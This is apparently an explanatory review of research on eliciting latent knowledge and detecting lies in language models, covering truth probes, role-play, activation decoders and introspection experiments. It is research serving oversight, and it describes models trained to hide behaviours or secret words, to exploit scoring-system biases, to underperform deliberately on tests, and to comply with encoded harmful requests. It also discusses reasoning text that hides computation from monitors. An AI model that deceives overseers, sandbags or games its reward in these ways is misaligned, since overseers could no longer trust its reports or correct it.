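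"Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision" tested contrast-consistent search (CCS) on six models and ten sets of questions. CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy, excluding one model that had trained on most of the questions. The models' zero-shot answers, meaning the answers to which they gave the higher probability, averaged 67.2% after a correction for bias toward one answer. A linear probe trained with labels scored 83.7%, so CCS missed much of the information that a linear probe could find.

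In the test most relevant to latent knowledge, Burns and colleagues put a series of wrongly answered questions before the real one, which should make a model that imitates its context more likely to answer wrongly too. The accuracy of UnifiedQA's own answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS on the same model went from 82.1% to 83.8%. This is what we would expect if the model kept a record of the truth separate from its answers. But the prompt didn't mislead most of the other models, so they couldn't show the same contrast.

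### Alice's opinion of a film

Google DeepMind researchers had hoped to use CCS to detect deception. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) explains why the consistency condition can't identify knowledge. For any feature h of a question that is either 0 or 1, a probe that outputs h for the "Yes" version and 1 − h for the "No" version has zero loss, because the two outputs add up to 1 and one of them is always 0. The feature could be the right answer, a character's answer, or whether the question has an even number of letters.

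The proof shows that such a probe would be optimal, but not that it can be linear or that training would find it. Farquhar and colleagues therefore ran experiments, most of them on Chinchilla, a base model with 70 billion parameters. The task was to classify film reviews as positive or negative. In the modified version, they described Alice in the prompt as an expert whose answers everyone copies, and after each review they randomly added either "Alice thinks it is positive" or "Alice thinks it is negative".

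CCS usually learned to identify the review's sentiment, but when the prompt included Alice's opinion, it learned to predict that opinion and did badly on the review. Two other methods that use no labels did the same. When the researchers instead ended each prompt with an irrelevant word, "Banana" for half and "Shed" for the other half, accuracy on the reviews fell to chance, and many of the CCS probes learned to detect which word was there.

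A subtler version gave Alice a general attitude instead of an explicit answer. In the examples at the start of the prompt, Alice classified texts by topic correctly unless they were about companies, which she always misclassified because she disliked capitalism. The probes then classified a new text on which Alice had expressed no view. When the text was about a company, nearly half of the CCS probes gave the wrong answer Alice would have given, though they differed from the other CCS probes only in their random starting weights. The other two methods were much less affected.

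These results refute the claim that consistency singles out knowledge, but a model could still contain a separate record of what is true. A plot of the activations showed two main groups, one for each of Alice's opinions, and each group was still divided by what the review actually said. Probes trained with correct labels also continued to work well. The activations contained both Alice's opinion and the content of the review, and CCS found whichever was more prominent. Farquhar and colleagues add that the probe may have detected only whether the word for Alice's opinion matched the word at the end of the prompt, rather than tracking her beliefs.

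In one defense of CCS, Burns suggested that a model would have only a few truthlike features, so researchers could check each of them. Farquhar and colleagues doubt this because they expect models to represent the beliefs of a great many people and groups.

Later methods have the same problem. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested a wider range of them on models from Meta's Llama 3.1 family. One task used statements from a fact-checking website, labeled for both factual correctness and political leaning. Most methods picked up political leaning even when the prompt asked about correctness. Training on labeled examples of an easier task, as some of the methods did, didn't reliably help, and combining several methods only partly helped.

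### Models that make mistakes for Bob

To test whether a model represents the right answer internally while giving a wrong one, researchers need a model that can answer correctly but reliably doesn't. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) made 96 such models by training eight existing models on each of 12 sets of questions. Each trained model answers correctly when the name "Alice" appears in the prompt and makes a particular kind of mistake when the name is "Bob". In the addition task, a model prompted with "Bob" accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high, so it would mark 23 + 45 = 78 as true and 23 + 45 = 68 as false.

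Mallen and colleagues trained probes only on prompts with Alice and then used them on prompts with Bob. They measured success with a score called AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a random true statement above a random false one. A perfect probe scores 1, guessing scores 0.5, and a probe that gets everything backward scores 0. They then calculated how much of the gap between Bob's answers and the truth each probe closed:

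gap recovered = (probe's score − score of a probe for Bob's answers) / (score of a probe for Alice's answers − score of a probe for Bob's answers).

The best type of probe recovered 89% of the gap. In a harder test, probes were trained on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested on the hardest quarter of Bob's. The best type then recovered 75%, an average score of about 0.79, compared with 0.53 for Bob's answers and 0.87 for Alice's. The probes worked most reliably in the middle layers and less predictably in later ones. A natural interpretation is that the model works out the right answer first and converts it into Bob's near the end, much as Joshi and colleagues' small arithmetic models computed both a true and a false answer.

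The model computed the right answer even when it didn't need it to work out Bob's. For addition problems it did need it, because a model can't tell whether the first digit of a sum is one too high without knowing the correct sum. In another task, the model judges whether one sentence implies or contradicts another, and Bob's answer depends only on whether the second sentence contains a word such as "not" or "never". The best type of probe recovered 86% of the gap there, slightly more than the 81% it recovered for addition.

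CCS did less well. It recovered 54% when trained on Alice's easy questions, but only 15% when trained on all the questions together, which is how its inventors intended it to be used.

These are good examples of latent knowledge, but the researchers produced them with a small amount of added training. The same training rewarded correct answers for Alice, which favored a model that kept computing them. A person who misleads a model in conversation, or a character it learned from years of text, might affect its activations differently.

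### Playing Darwin

Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, studied characters with outdated beliefs. They used ten historical figures, including Charles Darwin, and five general types of person from particular eras. For each character, they wrote 120 false statements that the character would have believed, such as that a substance called the luminiferous aether transmits light. They wrote another 120 false statements on similar topics that the character would have rejected. For Darwin, one of these was that the Sun orbits the Earth. Because all the statements are false, a difference between the two sets' scores must come from something other than whether the statements are true.

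The researchers ran the main experiments on the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 and repeated them on the smaller Qwen 3 8B. They produced the characters by describing the person in the prompt, supplying up to 32 biographical facts without a name, or training the model on 300 answers in character. They also used a more intensive method, Open Character Training, which starts with a short description of the character's voice and worldview. It trains the model to prefer answers that fit this description over its usual ones, then trains it further on text it writes about itself in character.

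For comparison, Sturgeon and colleagues also trained models on harmful medical advice. Such training can make a model behave badly on unrelated subjects, as can training on the insecure code that Marks and colleagues discuss. This effect is known as emergent misalignment. Sturgeon's team tested these models on false statements about other subjects, including denials of historical atrocities.

They rescaled each probe's scores so that false statements averaged 0 and true ones averaged 1. They also tested behavior by having the model assert a false claim, then asking, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." They used a separate question to check whether the model would use the claim in further reasoning. The results for Llama were as follows.

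| Added training | Shift in probe score toward "true" | Claims defended when challenged | Claims used in further reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 answers in character | +0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Open Character Training | +0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Harmful medical advice | +0.28 | 56% | 82% |

After being trained on the 300 answers, the model identified itself as the character 98% of the time, but its scores for the character's false beliefs barely changed. They ended at 0.43, compared with 0.86 for the character's true beliefs. In Sturgeon and colleagues' summary of the work, a model trained to play Darwin asserts that the aether fills all of space. When challenged, it replies, still in character, that it is no physicist and shouldn't have been so certain.

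Playing a role did move false claims that the character believed toward "true", relative to false claims that the character would have rejected. This happened for all 15 characters, both with a prompt and with the 300 answers. However, a separate probe that distinguished the two kinds of false claim pointed in a direction almost exactly perpendicular to the truth probe's. Llama therefore seems to represent what is true and what the character would accept in different ways, as the view with separate records predicts.

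Training on harmful advice had a different effect. The shift of 0.28 is for false statements about historical atrocities, while the two behavioral figures cover 390 false claims from all 13 categories tested, so the last row of the table isn't fully comparable with the others. Still, the model defended these false claims more often than ordinary truths, of which it defended 35%. Scores for neutral false statements hardly moved, so the model still distinguished true from false in general, but it had come to represent some very objectionable claims as closer to true. A character trained with the same method and the same amount of data showed a smaller shift, so the amount of training doesn't explain the difference.

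Sturgeon and colleagues suggest that ordinary role-play selects a character the model already contains, while training on harmful advice partly changes the model's worldview. Under the persona selection model, the probe may instead measure the default Assistant's beliefs, which would stay the same when the Assistant plays Darwin but change when training alters the Assistant itself. The experiment can't distinguish a record of the truth from a record of what an honest, well-informed Assistant believes.

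The probe's score may also be an imprecise measure of belief. False claims that people once believed are usually more plausible than arbitrary ones, and the probe may partly track plausibility. The score only weakly predicted which claims a model would defend. Models defended claims one standard deviation below the average score about 7% of the time, compared with 27% for claims one standard deviation above it.

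### Conversations that reverse the reading

*Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (Lampinen, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a result that looks like the opposite. The Google DeepMind researchers trained a probe on Gemma 3 27B using basic yes-or-no questions, such as whether sound can travel through the vacuum of space. The probe read the activations as the model processed the answer "Yes" or "No". For each question, the researchers subtracted the wrong answer's score from the right answer's. A positive total means the probe still scores the right answers higher overall, and a negative total means it scores the wrong ones higher.

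The researchers began with a conversation in which a user announces that it is "opposite day" and asks for the opposite of every real answer. After a few exchanges, the probe rated false answers as more factual than true ones. The probe might only have learned to detect the answer that fit the context, which is normally the true one. So they trained a new probe that also had to rate answers correctly on opposite day, and used it in the remaining experiments.

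The new probe still failed in two longer conversations. In one, a model discusses its own consciousness, and in the other it describes the spiritual power of chakras and eventually calls itself a god. Another system had produced both conversations, and the researchers replayed them to Gemma as though Gemma had written the model's side. By the end of each conversation, the probe classified right answers to questions about its topic as false and wrong answers as true, though it still classified most answers to general questions correctly.

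Gemma's own answers followed the same pattern. In both conversations, its accuracy on general questions fell only from 99% to 95%. Its accuracy fell from 86% to 36% on questions about consciousness, and from 78% to zero on questions about chakras. People can dispute the right answers to questions about a model's consciousness, so the chakra conversation is the clearer case.

Two further tests suggest that the change comes from playing a role. When two copies of a model argued about whether they were conscious, the probe's reading switched back and forth depending on which side was speaking. The readings hardly changed when the researchers gave Gemma a conversation in which a user asks for a story and receives one, written by another system, about a civilization inside the Sun. Lampinen and colleagues conclude that the representations adapt to the model's role, and that this does not necessarily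 mean its knowledge has changed.

The reversal appeared about a third of the way through the network, as soon as the probe could reliably read factual answers, and continued through the later layers. It therefore wasn't limited to the last few layers, where a model might be preparing its output. In the Bob models, by contrast, the middle layers kept the right answer. The reversal was weaker in a 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma and almost absent in a 4-billion-parameter version, so stronger models may be more prone to it.

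### Why the two results differ

Although their headlines suggest less agreement, both studies found that playing a role moved claims that belonged to the role toward "true" and did not move most unrelated facts. They differ in how far the role's claims moved, since the claims about chakras crossed to the true side but the aether claim in the Darwin role stayed on the false side.

Sturgeon and colleagues placed the statements in the user's message, whereas Lampinen and colleagues read the activations at the model's own answer. But Sturgeon and colleagues got similar results when they moved the statements into the model's message, so this difference is unlikely to be the main reason the two studies' results differ.

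A probe that seems to detect false answers may instead be detecting the prompts that produced them. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) collected 8,916 answers from three models, half of them given in the role of characters such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. They defined a false answer as one that contradicts what the default assistant consistently maintains. They then placed true and false answers after the same character prompt, so that a probe couldn't succeed by detecting the prompt. On Llama, two of the eight earlier types of probe tested had scored 0.86 and 0.90 when the prompts differed, but fell to 0.44 and 0.33, worse than guessing, when the prompt was the same.

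One cause was that the probes did not separate truth from following instructions. In one test, the model was told to add 7 and 6 and give the answer in square brackets. The correct number appeared in round brackets and a wrong one in square brackets. Seven of the eight types of probe scored the wrong number higher. The eighth scored the correct number higher, but it tended to give reversed readings elsewhere.

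Von Klinski and colleagues then trained a new probe on simple facts and on questions that the prompt told the model to answer falsely. This probe scored 0.98 with characters, whether or not the prompts differed. It also worked when the prompt said that a character privately believed 7 × 6 = 13 but didn't tell the model to say so. This is the best evidence that a model playing a role keeps a record that doesn't follow the character's beliefs. It also shows that a probe whose reading changes may have been tracking something else from the start.

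This can't fully explain Lampinen and colleagues' result, because their second probe had also trained on questions with instructions to answer falsely. The remaining difference is the conversation itself, since Von Klinski and colleagues used only single questions and answers and left longer conversations to future work. In a long conversation, the model's earlier messages already contain the claim, so asking about the claim partly tests whether the model will stand by what it said. *Not One Belief* (2026) followed a fixed probe across several turns of dialogue with Qwen2.5-7B and found that its reading moved with the answer the model kept after the user spoke again. This is consistent with the model's earlier statements affecting the reading, but it doesn't by itself show that the model has lost the original fact.

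Research on how models represent beliefs suggests a way for both results to be right. *Belief–Reality Separation Lives in Routing over a Shared Value Slot* reports that three models, when tracking both a fact and someone's belief about it, carried the two values in a shared part of their activations, called a slot. Replacing the part that carries the fact with the part that carries the belief moved the model's answer about reality 87–95% of the way to the believed value. A separate part, the router, selected which of the two values to use, and replacing it in the same way had little such effect.

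If long conversations work the same way, a probe that reads the shared slot might detect either the truth or the role's claim, depending on which the conversation had selected. The model could then still have the fact somewhere else even if the probe's reading reversed. Applying von Klinski and colleagues' probe to Lampinen and colleagues' conversations would be a good test of whether the model still has the fact.

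*Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* found that models represent traits such as assertiveness differently depending on which persona is active, and that this changes how well probes work. A probe fitted to the default assistant and used as a lie detector may therefore fail when the model has drifted away from that persona.

### When a reading counts as a belief

Finding information in a model's activations doesn't show that the model uses it, because a probe might combine signals that the rest of the network doesn't use. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), by Daniel Herrmann and Ben Levinstein, proposes four requirements for calling an internal representation a belief. The representation should be accurate on subjects where we expect the model to be right, and coherent, so that related beliefs fit together. It should be uniform, so that a method that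 finds beliefs on one subject also works on others. And the model should use it to produce its output.

Mendozza and Søgaard (2026) applied these standards to several models in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, presented at the computational linguistics conference ACL. They probed both the main stream of activations and single attention heads, the parts of a network that move information between tokens. Large models were accurate. Pushing activations along the directions the probes had found reliably changed the models' later behavior, which is evidence that the models use those directions. Training the probes on varied data gave directions that worked across subjects, but coherence was only moderate. Results were especially good for single heads.

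This is a reason to take the probes seriously, because it links them to something that affects what the model does. But a model could use a representation of expert opinion in the same way. *Still no lie detector for LLMs* argues that systems will often track the truth because it helps them achieve other goals, and that whether language models have beliefs is largely an empirical question. Predicting text is one such goal, and for much of that text, tracking expert opinion would work almost as well as tracking the truth.

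Another concern is that the boundary a probe draws between true and false might depend on the researcher's arbitrary choices. Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Representational Stability of Truth in Large Language Models*, using statements that are neither true nor false of the real world. Some come from well-known fiction, such as the claim that the city of Bikini Bottom is in the Pacific Ocean. Others are about invented things that no model should have read about, such as the claim that the city of Norminsk is in Jamoates. A probe normally learns to group both kinds with false statements. The researchers relabeled one kind as true, retrained the probe, and counted how many true statements about the real world it no longer classified as true.

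*Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, a revised version covering 21 models, reports that the share of truths the probe stopped classifying as true was typically below 2% for cities, 4% for medicines and 8% for word meanings. The invented statements often caused at least as many of these changes as the fictional ones. Dies and colleagues also put 100 of the fictional or invented statements in a prompt before asking the model about real facts. The model typically stopped endorsing 27% of the truths about cities it had previously accepted when the prompt contained fictional statements, and just over half when it contained invented ones.

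The two tests measure different things, so their results don't establish that these models kept an internal record that their answers didn't reflect. Changing the labels affects only the probe. The model never receives them, so its activations for "the city of Surat is in India" stay the same. The small losses show that true statements form a group that is hard to break up by relabeling other statements. Finding out whether the group persists under a misleading prompt would require probing the model after it had processed the prompt, as Lampinen and colleagues did.

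### Truth or informed opinion

All of these experiments use questions whose answers people know. Mallen and colleagues explain that this is unavoidable, because researchers need correct answers to measure a probe's success. Their harder questions were meant to imitate cases where people can't judge an answer, but someone could still judge the answer to each one.

On such questions, a well-informed person's opinion matches the truth. The experiments can therefore show that a model distinguishes the truth from what Bob, Darwin or a flat-earther would say, but not from what a careful modern expert would say. Sturgeon and colleagues define truth by modern consensus, and von Klinski and colleagues discard any question on which the default assistant disagrees with the accepted answer. As with TruthfulQA, a model that did nothing but simulate people could pass all of these tests if one of those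 people was a very good fact-checker.

A truth probe trained on labels from experts has the same problem as the reporter in the SmartVault. Correct labels fit both the truth and expert opinion, while mistaken labels fit only expert opinion. The probe is too simple to simulate a person by itself, but it can select a representation of informed opinion that the model has already learned.

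## Models' reports on their own processing

Questions about how a model works can separate the truth from expert opinion better than questions about cities or medicines. Human text contains many descriptions of how people add numbers, choose words and change their minds, but very few accurate descriptions of how a particular neural network does these things. If someone asks a model how it reached an answer, a human simulator should describe how a person would have reached it, while a direct translator should describe what the network computed, even if no person works that way. Researchers can then compare the description with what they find inside the network, and can also change the network's activations to see whether the description changes.

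A description that sounds introspective is, by itself, weak evidence of introspection. Lindsey (2026) points out in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* that models learn from text that includes demonstrations of introspection, so they can learn to act like introspective agents whether or not they are.

### How a model adds 36 and 59

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. They built an approximate copy of the network out of 30 million features, many of which correspond to recognizable concepts, and drew a graph of how the active features affected one another and the model's answer.

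The graph had two parallel paths. On one, a feature for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60 activated a feature for sums near 92. On the other, a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9 activated a feature for sums ending in 5. Together the paths gave 95, the closest number to 92 that ends in 5.

When the researchers asked the model how it got its answer, it described the schoolbook method, saying it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and then added 3, 5 and 1 to get 9. The researchers also traced how the model produced 95 in this longer conversation and found the same features as before. The model's description is partly right, because the network does use a memorized fact about 6 and 9. But the network estimates the size of the whole sum instead of carrying a 1 and adding the tens.

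Lindsey and colleagues explain the mismatch by saying that the model learned the two skills differently. It learned to explain addition by simulating the explanations in its training text, while it learned to add through whatever changes to the network improved its answers. Nothing in that second process required the method to match the explanations.

One case can show that a model may use one method and describe another, but not how often this happens. Lindsey and colleagues call their examples existence proofs and say that their graphs gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Because the graphs describe an approximate copy of the model, the researchers also tested important features in the original. The feature for numbers ending in 6 and 9 is also active when the model works out the year in some journal citations. Replacing it with a feature for two numbers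 ending in 9 changed the predicted year from 1995 to 1998, as expected if the model uses these features to add.

The model may have had no mechanism for putting its method into words, so the example doesn't show that it could have given an accurate description and gave a human one instead. The question was also ambiguous, since people who ask "how did you get that?" often want a way to check the answer, and the schoolbook method provides one. The test is now harder to repeat because a newer model could describe the two paths correctly from having read about this experiment.

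A model's report about itself can also be true only of a character it is playing. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) describes a preliminary experiment in which researchers told the same model that it was a preschool student and asked for the square root of 27. It replied that it didn't know, although it answered correctly without that instruction. The researchers traced the reply to features for preschool children and for role-playing as a child, which made "I don't know" more likely.

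### Reasoning written before the answer

In the addition example, the model explained its answer after giving it. Developers often have models write out their reasoning first, so that the answer can depend on it. Gao has argued that this may not be enough. People are very good at choosing a conclusion and then finding a reasonable-sounding path to it, so a model that imitates their writing may learn to rationalize even when the explanation comes first. The probability of an explanation would then be

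P(explanation) = sum over conclusions of P(conclusion) × P(explanation | conclusion).

Suppose hiring committees choose the applicant from the more famous university 70% of the time and then write a report justifying their choice. A model that imitates these reports will argue for that applicant, and then recommend them, 70% of the time. A different argument would have led to a different recommendation, but the quality of the argument had no effect on whether the model wrote it.

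Gao connects this to eliciting latent knowledge by treating the circuit that turns a model's thinking into text as a reporter. If the model's concepts differ enough from human ones, translating its actual thinking may take more work than simulating a person's rationalization. A language model has also had much practice producing such rationalizations, since its training text contains so many of them.

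Even if the explanation affects the answer, it might do so in ways that its words don't reveal. A model could use the text to store information unrelated to what the words mean, or use the extra tokens for computation that it never writes down. Developers can make the problem worse by rejecting models that write openly about deceiving people, because this favors models that write something innocent and then behave just as badly. Gao thought that the language models of the time might not have these problems, but was not sure that anyone should rely on that.

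The argument is strongest for problems that a model can solve without writing anything down, such as 36 + 59. On a long calculation, a model may have to write down intermediate results and read them back, so those results help produce the answer. The written steps could still leave out why the model chose that calculation.

### Training a model to read activations

Another approach is to train a separate model to answer questions about the first model's activations. Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024) did this in *LatentQA* with a decoder that starts as a copy of the model under study. The decoder takes activations from a middle layer of the original model and a question in ordinary language, and learns to answer correctly.

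To make a training example, the researchers might tell a model to act like a pirate and then ask it what color the sky is. They record the activations and train the decoder to answer questions such as "How will the assistant speak?" with "Like a pirate". For some examples, they withhold the activations from the instruction, because otherwise the decoder could read the word "pirate" from them. The activations from the question about the sky still contain some information about the instruction. The full data set has 16,732 examples.

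In one test, the decoder received activations from a phrase that mentioned, say, a basketball player, and had to name the player's sport. Its accuracy averaged 70% across six kinds of fact, compared with 38% for linear probes and 32% for Patchscopes, a similar method that involves no training. In another test, the model under study had secretly been told to play a famous scientist. Using only the activations from the user's message, the decoder identified the scientist about 19 percentage points more often than GPT-4 did from the whole conversation.

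However, another language model wrote the training answers from the text of the instruction and the conversation. The answers describe how a model with that instruction should behave, and nobody checked them against what the network had computed. Pan and colleagues warn that the decoder might learn to hallucinate, because nobody has true labels for activations. The SmartVault has the same labeling problem, except that its labeler is a human rather than a language model.

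In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained decoders on a wider range of tasks, with about a million examples in total. They kept the questions about instructions and added yes-or-no questions about texts, such as whether a movie review is positive. They also trained the decoders to predict the words just before or after the tokens whose activations they received. The correct words come directly from the text, so they don't depend on anyone's judgment.

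The researchers then tested the decoders on models with secrets. Each of 20 models had learned to give hints about a secret word without saying it. The decoder had trained only on activations from the original model, and the prompts didn't contain the word. It named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that looked inside the model. For models that followed a hidden, encoded instruction, the figures were 59% and 52%. On one of the three kinds of secret, a method that only prompted the model beat the decoder. Karvonen and colleagues also report that the decoders often guess wrong and usually answer even when their confidence is low.

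### Whose knowledge the decoder reports

A decoder is also a language model trained on human text, so it may be able to name a basketball player's sport after getting only the player's name from the activations. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) tested for this with several controls in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* They use "privileged information" to mean information that someone can get from a model's internal state but not by prompting it.

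They first gave an ordinary copy of the model the original text and the question, without activations. It averaged 64% on the same six kinds of fact, the same as the LatentQA decoder in their replication. With a second model, Ministral, the copy without activations averaged 68% and the decoder 61%. Next, they trained a model to reconstruct the input text from the activations and gave an ordinary model only the reconstruction and the question. That model did about as well as the decoder on most of the six kinds of fact. These controls show that a decoder could get the same scores without the model's knowledge, but not that the LatentQA decoder ignored that knowledge.

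For a stricter test, Li and colleagues trained models on biographies of people who don't exist. In one version, each person's favorite food and country fit the stereotypes associated with their name, and the decoder gave the right country 72% of the time. In another version, the researchers shuffled these details so that the names no longer predicted them, and accuracy fell to between 0% and 8%, depending on the type of question. The decoder's answers fit the unshuffled details better than the ones the model had learned. In a third version, both the names and the details were invented, and the decoder got every question wrong.

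The researchers also taught the decoder a set of invented biographies and then gave it activations from a model that had never encountered them. A faithful decoder should have scored zero, but this one averaged 27% across the six types of question. When the model under study had also learned the biographies, the decoder averaged 24%. Lucky guesses may account for part of both figures, because each type of question had at most ten possible answers. Still, of the results in these experiments, this one comes closest to a reporter presenting what it has learned itself as the predictor's knowledge.

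The decoders in that study were small, and their training didn't include the broader set of tasks Karvonen and colleagues used. On a new version of the shuffled biographies, decoders with the broader training averaged about 14% for three open models, compared with about 5% for untrained decoders. A decoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku reached 35%. The details weren't in the input and didn't fit the names, so the decoders must have got some information from what the models had learned. It is hard to say how good 14% is. The open models themselves answered more than 80% of open-ended questions about the people correctly but did little better than chance on yes-or-no versions, so the facts may not have been firmly represented in their activations.

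Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, tried to make reconstructing the text less useful during training. They had a language model split another model's written reasoning into an earlier and a later part and write a question about the later one. The question had to be hard to answer from the earlier text but plausibly answerable from its activations. With this and three other changes, the decoder's score on a new set of tests rose from 0.244 to 0.435, on a scale where chance is zero.

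The new decoder was less vague but still hallucinated often. It was more reliable when its repeated answers agreed. On a version of the secret-word test, it was right 46.6% of the time overall, and 94.3% of the time in cases where at least eight out of ten answers agreed. Only about a fifth of the cases met that threshold.

Some evidence also suggested that activations contain more information than the text does. When a model was about to change direction in its reasoning, an earlier decoder could explain the reason better than the model could after reading the full text. However, the decoder scored only 2.1 out of 5 and needed activations from the last 50 tokens. Bauer and colleagues note that in many settings people can learn as much by reading the model's written reasoning.

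They expect better results from natural language autoencoders, another recent method. These learn to compress a model's activations into a description in words and then rebuild the activations from it. Training rewards descriptions for the information they carry about the activations, so there is no labeler's opinion to imitate. But a description could carry that information by repeating the model's input text, or by using words in a way no reader would understand.

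### Noticing an inserted concept

The decoders are separate models. Lindsey tested whether a model can report on its own activations by changing them without changing the text. For example, to get a pattern for "bread", Lindsey recorded the model's activations after the request "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average for the same request about other words. Lindsey then added this pattern to the model's activations while asking whether it detected an injected thought and, if so, what the thought was about.

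A simulator that used only the text would answer the same way with or without an injection. Claude Opus 4.1, which performed best in the study along with Opus 4, noticed the injection and named the concept about 20% of the time under the best settings. It never claimed to detect an injected thought in 100 trials without an injection. To count as a success, the model had to report the injection before it mentioned the concept, so it couldn't have inferred the injection from its own words. Injecting the same patterns while the model answered unrelated questions whose correct answer was "no" didn't make it more likely to say "yes".

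The failures were often strange. After an injection of "ocean", the model wrote, "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." Stronger injections could make a model write about nothing else, or produce garbled text. Even in the successes, only the detection and the name of the concept were verifiable. The model often added that the thought felt intrusive or intense, but Lindsey suspects such details may be made up.

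In another experiment, Lindsey inserted an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into the model's reply and then asked whether the model had meant to say it. The model usually called the word an accident. But when Lindsey also added the pattern for "bread" to the activations from before the reply, the model accepted the word as intentional. The text was the same in both cases, so the model must have used its earlier activations to judge whether the word was intended. Its second answer was still wrong, because Lindsey had added both the word and the pattern.

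These abilities don't seem to come from pretraining alone. None of the base models Lindsey tested reported an injected thought more often when there was one than when there wasn't. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) found the same for the base version of Gemma 3 27B, which reported an injected thought about 40% of the time with or without an injection. One would expect this from a model that has learned how people talk about their thoughts but has nothing to base such a report on.

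The same study followed OLMo 3.1 32B through its stages of post-training. After learning from example responses, the model still claimed to detect thoughts that weren't there. It began to distinguish between when a thought was present and when it wasn't only after training on pairs of better and worse responses. The pairs didn't have to be about any particular subject, but the ability didn't appear when the researchers trained the model only on the better response from each pair. Imitation therefore wasn't enough in this model, but a common form of preference training was, even though it wasn't meant to teach introspection.

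Post-training can also hide a model's ability to detect injected concepts. Assistants often learn to deny having thoughts, and removing the direction associated with refusing requests from Gemma's activations raised its detection rate from 10.8% to 63.8%, though false reports also rose from zero to 7.3%. Adding a single trained pattern to the activations raised detection by 75 percentage points without increasing false reports. In *Latent Introspection* (2026), researchers injected a concept into earlier text, removed it, and then simply asked the model about it. The probability of "yes" rose only from 0.2% to 0.3%. A flat denial may therefore be a learned habit, and is weak evidence of what information the model has.

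Critics have suggested that injecting a concept merely pushes models toward "yes", or that models detect only that something is unusual. Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, injected a concept at one of ten marked positions and asked the model to say which one, or to answer "none", so that a bias toward "yes" would not help it. They read the answer from the first token, so no other language model had to judge it.

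| Model | Injections located correctly | Correct "none" answers without an injection |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44% | 63% |
| Qwen3 4B | 54% | 89% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 66% | 88% |

Guessing a position would score 10%. The models scored even lower with random patterns of the same size, so they weren't just responding to the size of the change. The researchers chose these concepts because the models located them well, so the scores overstate how well the models would do on concepts in general.

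Zou and colleagues also found one or two attention heads in each model that helped determine which position the model reported. When they directed those heads to a different position, the model usually reported that position instead, though Gemma did so less reliably. The reports therefore depended on an identifiable internal process. Zou and colleagues count detecting an unusual internal state as a form of introspection if the report depends on that state in the right way.

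That seems reasonable, but naming the injected word is a much simpler task than describing how the model adds 36 and 59. The injected pattern comes from a word, and the network already has a path from that pattern back to the word. To describe how it adds, the model would have to represent several steps and how they fit together, which none of these experiments tested.

### Training a model to describe its own behavior

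Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, trained models to report habits they had picked up in training. They made hundreds of versions of one model, each with a known behavior, such as introducing errors when asked to fix spelling. They then trained a single adapter, like the one in Split Personality Training, to make each version describe its own behavior. Because the researchers had chosen the behaviors, they knew the right descriptions without having to judge the models' answers.

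Another project had trained 56 models to hide behaviors such as promoting a country's interests. With the adapter, 50 of them described their hidden behavior correctly at least once. An AI investigator that could use the adapter identified the behavior 59% of the time, compared with 53% with the next-best tool and 44% with the best earlier tool for examining a model's internals.

The adapter also worked on a model that, like the corrupted Llama in the Split Personality tests, secretly exploited biases in its scoring system. Over 100 questions, the model reported 16 of 52 such habits with the adapter and 2 without it. But it never reported their common aim, which was to get high scores. In another test, models had learned to comply with harmful requests written in code. The investigators identified the compliance at least once in seven of nine models, but the models never mentioned the code.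 Shenoy and colleagues note that the name of the code had appeared only in users' messages, so the models had never learned to produce it.

The method's main weakness is that a model tends to report some of the behaviors from the adapter's training even when it has none of them. With the adapter, two models that deliberately underperformed on tests described something like underperformance in 33% of their answers, compared with almost 16% for similar models without that behavior. Such a report is therefore a reason to investigate a model, but not proof that it has the behavior.

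Very small adapters worked surprisingly well. On a 14-billion-parameter model, a minimal adapter in a single layer achieved 69% of the full adapter's performance. Shenoy and colleagues take this as evidence that the information was already accessible and that the model needed only a little help to report it. If so, models need little extra to put their learned habits into words, at least for habits that people can easily describe.

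The researchers don't claim that the adapter produces introspection in the strict sense, which requires access to facts about oneself beyond what the training data reveals. A model might also identify its habit by predicting how it would respond to various requests and describing the pattern, as an outside observer would. A harder test would be to train many models to reach the same answers by different known methods, teach an adapter to report the method, and then ask an unaltered model how it adds 36 and 59. The model's behavior alone wouldn't reveal its method, and the explanation taught in school would be wrong.

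## Questions whose answers no person knows

Lindsey and colleagues could check Claude 3.5 Haiku's account of how it added 36 and 59 because they had traced the addition inside the network. People have no way to check the answers to many of the questions they would most like to ask a very capable model. A direct translator and a human simulator agree wherever a well-informed person would be right, so which one training has produced matters most on the questions people can't check.

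Sometimes people lack an answer because they lack the evidence. Friedl and colleagues give the example of Neptune, which astronomers inferred from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus. They could only calculate its position until September 1846, when Johann Galle found the planet with a telescope, one degree from where they had predicted. In other cases, people have the evidence but can't interpret it. A drone might send its operator the same laser measurements that its AI uses. The operator would see only a cloud of points, while the AI could work out the shapes and distances of nearby objects. In both cases, developers can't reward the AI for correct answers until they have a way to find out which answers are correct.

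### Filling in the last cell

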